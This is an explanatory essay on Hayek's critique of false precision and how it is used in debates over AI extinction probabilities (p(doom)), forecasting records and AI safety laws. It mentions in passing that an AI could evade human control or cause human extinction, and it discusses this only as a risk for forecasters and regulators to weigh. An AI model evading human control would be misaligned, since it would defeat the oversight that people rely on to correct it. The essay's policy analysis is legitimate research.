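# Hayek's "pretence of knowledge" in the debate over AI doom estimates and AI governance

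## What did Hayek mean by the pretence of knowledge?

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist who argued for most of his career that nobody can know enough about a society to run it from the centre. He made that argument the subject of his Nobel prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). Critics now use the lecture in the debate over artificial intelligence. Some cite it against p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, appeals to Hayek against confident predictions of where AI will lead. Others cite it against proposals for governments to direct how AI develops.

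### A false theory with good statistics

Hayek spoke in Stockholm on 11 December 1974, at a time of accelerating inflation, and he blamed economists for it: "as a profession we have made a mess of things." He meant the policy of managing total demand to secure full employment. Its supporters reasoned that employment rises and falls with total spending on goods and services, so a government that keeps total spending at the right level can keep people in work permanently. Caldwell's *Hayek's Nobel* (2016) points out that this is the Keynesian theory, though Hayek doesn't use the word. The policy had a decent record. According to Law & Liberty's *Knowledge's Limits and a Nobel Economist's Humility*, Western economies generally had steady growth, low unemployment and low inflation in the decades after 1945, and confidence weakened only from the late 1960s, when high unemployment and growing inflation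 occurred together.

Hayek instead attributed unemployment to a mismatch between the goods people want and the goods that workers and equipment are being used to produce. He thought changes in relative prices and wages would normally move workers and equipment to where they are needed, but monopolies and governments prevent this by fixing prices. Extra money hides the mismatch by creating jobs, but these last only while the money supply keeps growing, and perhaps only while its growth accelerates. When the growth slows, unemployment returns.

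Nobody could quantify this account. Measuring the distortion would mean comparing actual prices and wages with those at which every willing worker would find a job, and no one knows the latter. Total spending and total employment are easy to measure. So economists, in Hayek's telling, treated the one correlation they could measure as the only causal link that mattered, and ended up with better "scientific" evidence for a false theory than anyone could offer for a true one. He called this habit of copying the methods of physics in fields where they do not fit "scientism", which he had defined some thirty years earlier as a "mechanical and uncritical application of habits of thought".

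If statistics cannot confirm the true theory, they will not do much to expose a false one either, and Hayek admits that complexity makes bad theories harder to eliminate. He bases his confidence in his own account on facts of everyday experience and the logic connecting them. He does accept that it would be wrong if a general rise in wages, with the money supply held constant, did not lead to unemployment. But a reader can accept what he says about measurement and still doubt what he says about unemployment. Caldwell reads the lecture in much this way, as a lecture about method that uses economics mainly as an example.

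### Organized complexity and the ball game

Hayek drew on Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation to explain why an economist has to plead ignorance where a physicist would be expected to produce a figure. Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, used the example of a billiard table. Physicists can use classical mechanics to trace one ball, and with more trouble two or three, but tracing ten or fifteen is impracticable. With millions of balls on a very large table, the problem gets easier again because physicists can calculate averages instead, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second. Weaver called this disorganized complexity (Hayek wrote "unorganized"). A life insurance company relies on the same principle when it reliably estimates how many customers will die without knowing when any one of them will.

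The averages work only while the balls move randomly. If the balls are lined up along one side and sent off in parallel, they never collide, and the statistical method gives the wrong answers. Weaver's third class of problem, organized complexity, involves systems whose behaviour depends on how their many parts are connected, so statistics about the parts are not enough to predict it. One of his examples was the price of wheat.

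Hayek argued that all of social science deals with organized complexity, where relative frequencies cannot replace knowledge of the individual elements as they can when complexity is unorganized. The price of a good, for example, depends on what each buyer and seller knows and on how their dealings connect, and an average over all of them discards this information.

Weaver thought science had to learn to handle organized complexity over the next fifty years, and he was hopeful that it would. He expected help from the new electronic computers and from mixed teams of specialists like those that had planned wartime convoys. Hayek borrowed Weaver's distinction but did not share his optimism. He said that once somebody had all the relevant facts, a modern computer could easily put them into the formulae and derive a prediction. But he thought the hard part was getting the facts, and that science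 had little to contribute to that.

Hayek accepted that equations can describe the general shape of a market in which everything depends on everything else, even when nobody can fill in the values. He objected to economists trying to find those values. He quoted Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of mathematical economics, who had called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could ascertain all the data. He also cited the Spanish schoolmen of the sixteenth century, who held that only God knew the mathematical price of a thing.

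Hayek uses a ball game between a few people of roughly equal skill to illustrate what social scientists can and cannot predict. An observer who knew each player's state of attention, and the condition of their hearts, lungs and muscles at every moment, could probably predict the result. But he cannot find these things out, so the result lies outside what science can predict, however well he understands how each factor would affect play. He can still predict a good deal. If he knows the rules of various games, he will soon recognise which one is being played, and will know which kinds of action to expect and which not to.

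Hayek called this a pattern prediction, meaning a testable prediction of the general kind of outcome, without its particular details or magnitudes. People who quote the lecture tend to leave out "testable", but Hayek said he was "anxious to repeat" that such predictions can be falsified and therefore have empirical content. An observer who says the game is football, for example, is wrong if the players hit the ball over a net. Hayek conceded that pattern predictions are a second best, but he preferred them to "a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false", the phrase that gave the lecture its title. He objected to claiming more precision than one has. People who make vaguer forecasts follow his advice if they can say what would prove them wrong.

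### Where false precision leads

Hayek thought overconfidence was fairly harmless in physics, where a researcher who attempts the impossible may stumble on something useful. He feared it in social matters because people who believe that some exercise of power would have good effects are likely to give an authority new power to coerce others. Even if the power is not bad in itself, he said, its use tends to interfere with the ordering forces on which people depend without understanding them.

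Hayek closed by contrasting a craftsman, who shapes his material into the object he has in mind, with a gardener, who cannot build a plant and so provides the conditions for it to grow. He wanted policymakers to act like gardeners, which still leaves them plenty to do, since gardeners water, prune and fence. Elsewhere in his work he accepted some safety rules. He ruled out trying to determine the result in detail.

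The lecture also discusses a doom forecast, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for a group of notables called the Club of Rome. The report used a computer simulation of population growth, resource depletion and environmental damage to make dire projections about the world's future. Hayek cited it as an example of claims that laymen cannot judge, since they cannot tell legitimate uses of the name of science from illegitimate ones. He said the media had given the report enormous publicity but had kept silent about the "devastating criticism" it received from competent experts. His footnote cites the economist Wilfred Beckerman's *In Defence of Economic Growth* (1974) for a systematic examination of the report, and the economist Gottfried Haberler's *Economic Growth and Stability* (1974) for a list of earlier criticisms by experts.

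The passage offers less than people who later cite it might want. Hayek does not examine the model or say which of its assumptions is wrong. He relies on other experts, which is a little odd in a lecture about the false authority of experts, and his stated worry is how people use the prestige of science. He does not argue that nobody can forecast a collapse. By the lecture's own standard, the objection would apply to forecasts of dates and quantities. A claim that a certain kind of growth must run into some limit would be a pattern prediction, which could be tested and might be wrong.

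Hayek himself made a forecast on the same question in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), his last book. He rejected the Club of Rome's call for an end to growth and wrote that there was "no danger whatever" of the world's population outgrowing its raw materials in any foreseeable future. He expected the rate of population growth to peak by the end of the century, if it had not already done so, because growth was already slowing and wealthy groups showed no tendency to multiply without limit. Although he hedged the timing, this was a confident forecast about the fate of the whole species, so he evidently did not think that the complexity of society made such questions unanswerable.

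### Dispersed knowledge and the price of tin

The lecture builds on an argument Hayek made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that economists usually ask how best to allocate resources when all the relevant facts are given, but in a real society no single person ever has all those facts. The knowledge problem is that the knowledge needed to direct an economy is dispersed among many people, in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and one planner cannot gather it.

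Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command the available scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts. His argument was about "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place." A shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next month, and a factory manager knows of an idle machine. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be important for a particular decision. So the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot".

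The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices give him the information he needs. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who use tin respond to the higher price by using less, and they don't need to know which of the two happened. Some switch to substitutes, which raises their price, so the users of those substitutes economise too. The adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone involved knows how it began. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network in which each producer watches a few dials. He claimed only that people "move in the right direction", not that the adjustments are perfect.

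A planner could not get the same result by asking everybody beforehand what they know, because people discover or recall much of it only when they plan or act. A post on the blog Conversable Economist extends the tin example to show this. Users of tin do not know how much they could save until scarcity forces them to experiment, and other producers do not know how much more they could supply until they try. We can predict that users will conserve and rival suppliers will expand, but nobody, including the firms themselves, knows in advance which of them can do so most cheaply. Hayek makes the same point in *The Fatal Conceit*, where he says that much of the knowledge a person can use comes to mind only while he is making plans for action.

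*The Fatal Conceit* adds an account of where such arrangements come from. Its central idea is spontaneous order, which arises from many people's actions without anyone having designed it. Markets, languages and moral customs are examples. Hayek argued that groups that happened to adopt rules about property, honesty and contract grew and absorbed outsiders, and that the rules spread with them, although the people who followed the rules could not have said what they were good for. The fatal conceit is the belief that people can deliberately design a social order to their wishes. To argue against it, Hayek used the example of a chemist, who cannot make a crystal by putting each atom in its place but can set up conditions in which the crystal forms. He accepted that reason could be used to criticise and even reject inherited institutions, cautiously and piece by piece, but denied that a planner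 could replace the whole order with something better.

Accounts differ on how much of the book is Hayek's own prose. In *The Fatal Deceit*, Ebenstein argues from surviving correspondence that the editor, W. W. Bartley, rewrote it heavily after Hayek fell ill in 1985. A review of Hayek's book, *Hayek and the Forces of History*, holds that the central ideas were already in the original manuscripts. The answer matters little to the AI debate, since Hayek had already warned against a "fatal striving to control society" in his 1974 lecture.

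### Prediction and direction

People who cite Hayek often treat two of his claims as one. The first, about prediction, is that an observer of a system of organized complexity can foresee the general pattern but not particular events, because he cannot ascertain the particular facts that determine them. The second, about direction, is that a central authority cannot run an economy as well as people who act on their own knowledge and respond to prices. Both claims rest on the premise that nobody can gather all the particular facts. In the lecture, Hayek also links them through motive, saying that people who think they can predict society go on to demand the power to shape it.

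The claims about prediction and control are still separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives the example of a scientist who may be able to predict that insects will evolve resistance to a pesticide, though no one can prevent it. Some control is also possible without detailed prediction. A town council can ban fireworks in a dry summer without knowing which house would have burned.

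Someone who argues that a p(doom) of 20 per cent has no statistical basis is relying on Hayek's claim about prediction. That argument is not by itself a reason to oppose a law requiring AI companies to test their models. Someone who argues that officials cannot know which AI systems the companies ought to build is relying on his claim about direction, and that argument has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

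## Is a number for the chance of AI catastrophe a pretence of knowledge?

Published figures for p(doom) run from almost nothing to near certainty. Scribner (2026) collected several for the news site Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance at 99.99 per cent. Elon Musk has said about 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, between 10 and 25. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave 10 to 20 per cent in August 2026 and added that anybody who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess."

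Estimates of p(doom), the chance of AI catastrophe, can have different deadlines and conditions. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50 per cent with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects a slowdown could accept Williams's figure and still have a low p(doom).

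In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as wars and elections. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The newest figures come from an expert panel in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

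| Year | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2026 | Experts, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
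| 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The 2026 panel considered a catastrophe that most of humanity might survive, so its figures are not p(doom) in the strict sense. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2023 survey, defends its median in its *FAQ* by saying that four versions of the question got similar answers, though one produced 10 per cent. That suggests researchers hold a fairly stable opinion, but it doesn't show whether the opinion has any basis.

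In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities at all, because the answers hide how unsure and divided researchers are. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most, and only 3 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk. But this measures priorities, and a researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

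The most alarming recent headline figure also measures something other than p(doom). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but the definition of catastrophe included financial losses of $100 billion. Neil Thompson, who worked on the study, says in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that nuclear power or aviation would treat risks at that level as intolerable. But engineers in those industries can estimate failure rates from decades of operation. Thompson is comparing those rates with a panel's opinions, which gives the opinions the kind of borrowed authority Hayek complained about.

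### Which critics are Hayekians?

Tyler Cowen brought Hayek into the argument in March 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He argued that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would change, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" and considered every specific scenario pretty unlikely. He also suspected that people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, because destruction is easier to describe than how a transformed society would hold together. At some point, he wrote, "your inner Hayekian (Popperian?) has to take over" and pull you away from these concerns.

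That is the essay's only reference to Hayek. Cowen does not cite the Nobel lecture, and his question mark makes it unclear whether he means Hayek or Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientific claims must be open to refutation. The essay also does not discuss Hayek's distinction between patterns and details. Any particular sequence of passes in a football match is very unlikely, but one side usually wins. Similarly, many different scenarios could lead to extinction, so each could be unlikely without the total probability being small.

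The policy writer Dean Ball also mentions Hayek in Hyperdimensional's *Let's talk about AI x-risk*, where he calls large neural networks spontaneous orders. The two most detailed critiques of p(doom) do not mention Hayek. Narayanan and Kapoor's critique makes a similar argument, and the other, the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026), cites Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability with a similar name.

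Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to point to past cases. A car insurer, for example, uses the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is much of a guide to losing control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to use a theory. Nobody has observed a catastrophic asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, which Hayek would have called organized complexity, and nobody has a comparable model of these.

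Without either kind of support, they say, a forecaster has only a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the strength of a number that nobody can justify to those people, though they do not object in principle to giving a subjective probability for a unique event.

They also suspect that the numbers are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. This finding fits their suspicion, but it fits equally well with the view that people become worried once they understand the arguments.

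In its essay, the Cosmos Institute relies on Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty for which no well-founded odds can be calculated. A roulette player faces risk, because the odds are known. Someone who puts 15 per cent on extinction treats Knightian uncertainty as if it were that kind of risk. The institute also objects that no outcome could refute the figure. If a person says 30 per cent and all goes well, the estimate had already given that outcome a 70 per cent chance.

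Taken alone, this second complaint would also discredit weather forecasts, since a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow is compatible with either rain or dry weather. We trust weather forecasters because it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which they give a 30 per cent chance. The essay accepts this for ordinary forecasting but replies that there is no such series of cases for extinction. Much therefore depends on whether a forecaster's record on other questions can substitute for that series.

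### What a track record can reveal

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Even a forecaster who gives the true chance has the first term in their expected score, so only the second term penalizes getting the probability wrong.

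If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the tenfold exaggeration adds an expected penalty of only (0.009)², or 0.000081, to the forecaster's score. A forecaster who correctly gives an everyday event a 70 per cent chance will score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. That difference of 0.40 is due to luck, and it is about 5,000 times the expected penalty for the exaggeration.

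Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many questions it would take to show which of two forecasters is better. They imagine one who always states the true chance and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes about a trillion questions before the better forecaster is 95 per cent likely to have the better Brier score. Giving both the same questions would cancel much of the luck and reduce the number to tens of thousands, still far more than the 172 in the 2022 tournament.

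They use the point against high estimates, but with the Brier score it applies equally to low ones. If the true chance is 1 per cent and a sceptic says 0.1 per cent, the penalty is again 0.000081. Other scores penalise the sceptic more. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset.

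In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's organisers scored the 38 questions whose answers they now know. The superforecasters, who had given much lower estimates of extinction than the experts, were about as accurate as the experts across all the questions but less accurate on AI. Over four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent.

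Superforecasters seem to have generally expected less change, which helped them on questions outside AI. They and the experts both expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, but the experts were further off. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

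None of this shows that a high p(doom) is correct. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Someone who correctly predicts rapid AI progress may still be wrong that it will end badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate, so their fears had not distorted their judgement of near-term progress. But those tests give little evidence about whether people will keep control of AI.

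Forecasters could instead build a track record by forecasting smaller disasters. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the superforecasters gave 70 per cent. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his studies of forecasting, in which AI systems predict harms of increasing size. These systems give AI a less than 5 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Harford thinks we might well learn something about larger risks from the smaller losses. Small asteroid impacts do help us estimate the risk of large ones, because the same physics governs both. It is much less clear that a faulty power-grid controller and an AI that evades human control have enough in common for the frequency of one to indicate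 the frequency of the other.

### Acting without a number

Scott Alexander, who blogs about science and AI, answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would be comforted by not knowing what to expect. Base rates do not settle the matter either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

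Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 33 per cent. He also says that a person with no information about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. This rule is weak because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If we ask whether AI will kill everyone, enrich everyone or change little, an even split gives each outcome a third. Alexander himself makes much the same criticism of people who list a hundred scenarios and give each of them 1 per cent. But ignorance does not yield a low figure by default. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) examines a model in which disaster requires several layers of protection to fail. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, someone with no opinion about them should give doom a higher probability than first appears.

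The name of the fallacy is a little unfair to Cowen, because he did give a reason for going ahead. He expected the unusual stability of recent decades to end whatever anyone did about AI, so there was no "ongoing stasis" to choose, and a society that held back would face upheaval without getting anything in return. This is a fair reply to someone who wants the world to stand still. It applies less to precautions that would let development continue, and Cowen himself has funded work on making AI safe. His reply also depends on forecasts that a thorough agnostic could not make, since he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably and rules out international cooperation.

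A person who declines to state a probability still has to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the risk of losing 1,000. If the chance of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves 500*p* on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent. Anyone who accepts those terms and turns the precaution down is acting as if *p* were below 0.2 per cent. Even at the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, the precaution would be worth taking.

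A Hayekian can answer that nobody knows the precaution halves the risk. A rule that slows careful companies might give the lead to careless ones, and so raise the risk. Suppose the rule has a 60 per cent chance of halving the risk and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by half. The expected reduction is then only a tenth, and *p* has to exceed 1 per cent for the rule to be worth adopting. If the two chances are equal, the expected reduction is zero and the rule is not worth adopting at any value of *p*.

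## Do AI regulators face the knowledge problem that Hayek saw in central planning?

Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, a Washington advocacy group, applies Hayek's knowledge problem to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026). He argues that no government knows which rules would reduce the risk from AI. To steer the technology, officials would have to know how people will use it, which uses will do harm and which remedies will work. Part of this knowledge is dispersed among developers and users, and the rest does not exist yet because nobody has tried the uses in question. Few experts foresaw the businesses that people would build on the internet or the smartphone, and Depp expects AI to surprise them too.

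On this view, only experiment and competition can produce the missing knowledge. Companies try things, customers reject many of them, and other companies learn from the failures. A rule written beforehand forbids some of these trials, so nobody finds out whether the rule was a mistake. Such a rule may also concentrate power. According to The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, Sam Altman of OpenAI encouraged federal licensing of advanced models at a 2023 Senate hearing, while the head of Stability AI, a smaller competitor, warned that licensing would entrench the established companies.

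Rules can write a regulator's mistake into law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate AI, but two of their examples support the critics of regulation. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, legislators would have had to pass another law to change the threshold.

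Marinho (2025) argues in *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* that AI's supply chain is too complex for central regulation. Marinho draws on Leonard Read's essay about a pencil, which no single person knows how to make, and is responding to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who favours broad regulation. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may change the case for decentralization itself. Read's example is a good reason for a government not to run the supply chain, but a government can still ban lead in a pencil's paint without knowing how to make the pencil.

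It isn't clear how much regulation Depp would accept. Depp opens the article, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, by asking whether government can regulate AI effectively at all, and answers no. The Committee for Justice summarizes Depp's position more mildly, as a call for humility and room for experiment, not a regulatory vacuum. To defend the "no", Depp would need an argument that covers every kind of rule, and some rules require much less knowledge than others.

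### How much officials would have to know

State AI laws mostly require developers to disclose information. New York's law requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. California's SB 53 also requires published frameworks, but gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

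Two federal proposals go further. As Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Some campaigners want a global pause. In the best-known request, a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

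| Measure | What officials would have to know | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and published safety frameworks | Which companies to cover, and what counts as an incident | California's SB 53 in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audits | What a competent audit looks like | Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
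| Approval before release | Whether a particular model is safe enough before the public has used it | MONITOR Act proposed, not law |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | How to measure capabilities, and how fast they can safely grow | SAFE AI Act a discussion draft, not law |
| Global pause | What to stop, when to resume, and whether every country is complying | No international agreement |

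The Hayekian objection is weak against the reporting laws. Each company writes its own safety framework, so officials don't have to know what a safe model looks like. Winter and Bullock note that these laws essentially require documents that the leading companies were already publishing voluntarily. Legislators still have to decide which companies to cover, and they can get this wrong. New York's revenue threshold will not become obsolete when training gets cheaper, as the threshold in SB 1047 would have. But a company with little revenue could still build a dangerous model.

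An auditor needs access and some technical skill to check whether a company followed its own plan. Judging whether the plan is good enough requires knowing which precautions work, and nobody knows that very well for the most advanced models.

The objection is much stronger against requiring approval before release. People discover many of a model's uses only after they start using it, so officials who tried to weigh all its benefits and harms in advance would be guessing. They would need to know less if they tested only for a few extreme dangers, such as whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Such testing is closer to predicting a pattern than to planning an industry. Limits on how fast capabilities grow are harder to defend this way, because officials would have to choose a safe speed and nobody has a theory for calculating one.

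Governments can order a global pause in AI development without predicting what each laboratory would have invented. But they would need some way to decide when to end it, and the pause would prevent some of the experiments that could inform that decision.

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both a pause and a global AI regulator, mostly for reasons that would apply even if regulators knew exactly what to ban. He expects countries to refuse to sign a treaty or to cheat on it. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, did not sign the 1997 treaty against land mines. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. Thierer also fears that a body able to police AI research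 everywhere would need mass surveillance.

Hayek's name does not appear in the study. Thierer's connection to him is more explicit in LSE's *Defending technological dynamism and the freedom to innovate* (2026), the notice for a lecture on what Hayek and other thinkers can teach about defending innovation.

### Poisons, smoke and matches

Hayek did not regard every regulation as central planning. In chapter 3 of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that a government could ban certain poisons, or require precautions in their use, without damaging competition. The only question was whether the benefits exceeded the social costs. He also saw that prices fail when harm falls on people outside the transaction, such as neighbours who never agreed to put up with a factory's smoke. In such cases, he wrote, "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism."

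In chapter 15 of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek wrote that a government may forbid the sale of phosphorus matches for health reasons, or allow it only with certain precautions. Whether it should do so depends on the costs and gains in that case, not on a general principle. He kept a strong presumption against such rules because people underestimate their cost, and in particular cannot count the developments that the rules prevent. But he rejected on principle letting officials decide at their discretion who may supply a good, in what quantity and at what price.

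Hayek even accepted some licensing. He thought a government could restrict the sale of poisons or firearms to qualified people, as long as anyone who met the conditions had a right to a licence that they could enforce in court. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could pass this test if companies knew the conditions in advance and could insist on approval once they had met them. But nobody can yet write a complete set of conditions for a safe model, so officials would probably need a good deal of discretion, which Hayek distrusted more than rules.

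Hayek's examples rule out a Hayekian objection to safety rules as such, but they do not settle the argument in favour of AI regulation, because they involve harms that people had already observed. Doctors had seen what phosphorus did to the jaws of match workers before governments banned it, and anyone could see factory smoke.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The Daily Economy's article relies on Hayek to argue that markets regulate AI better than officials could. It says the market reacts immediately when a product misleads or harms people, and the company fixes the fault or loses customers. This is plausible for a chatbot that insults its users, but less so when the victim is not a customer. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the model's other customers have no particular reason to leave. The article would leave new kinds of harm to the civil courts, which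 do not have to predict harm because they judge cases after it has happened. Compensation after the fact is possible for a data breach but not for human extinction.

People can learn by trial and error only if someone survives the errors. Thierer quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error", and accepts much of this argument. Thierer considers precautionary rules most justifiable when a harm is, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, so the remaining disagreement is about how probable it is and whether the rules would prevent it.

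Critics can reply that caution may also do permanent damage. Winter and Bullock think that rules which made nuclear power too expensive have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would probably continue the research if democracies restricted it. A government therefore needs some reason to think that a precaution reduces the risk, and can't justify it just by pointing out that extinction is permanent.

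Thierer also recalls that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life would end before the end of the century unless the world united under a single government. No world government appeared, and humanity survived. This is a good reason to distrust people who offer one drastic remedy as the only hope, but a weak argument for doing nothing, because governments responded to nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections. Thierer says nobody can tell how much these measures contributed to humanity's survival and how much the difficulty of making the weapons did.

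### Rules that gather knowledge

Winter and Bullock base their proposal on the assumption that nobody can say what advanced AI will do. They also assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years and that a competent agency takes years to build. They therefore want governments to avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate well if necessary. Governments would collect reports from companies, test models, protect whistleblowers, help laboratories guard against theft and hire technical experts. Where legislators do write rules in advance, they could use "if-then commitments", which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a certain dangerous capability.

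Reporting rules give regulators some of the knowledge that the critics say they lack. The Biden administration proposed one for the most advanced systems, and Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

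The number of companies matters for the Hayekian argument because, although knowledge about the uses of AI is dispersed among millions of people, a handful of companies hold much of the knowledge about the most advanced models. Unlike a shortage of tin, a dangerous result in a company's test does not change any price. The engineer who sees the result is Hayek's "man on the spot", and the employer may prefer to keep it quiet. SB 53 protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that covers everyone.

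A regulator can learn from reports what companies know, but not what nobody knows yet. Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee distinguish these two problems in *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). They begin with a line from Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit* about "how little they really know about what they imagine they can design". American agencies already ask for public comments before adopting a rule, which helps them collect dispersed knowledge. But consultation can't reveal how companies will adapt to the rule or what people will invent afterwards.

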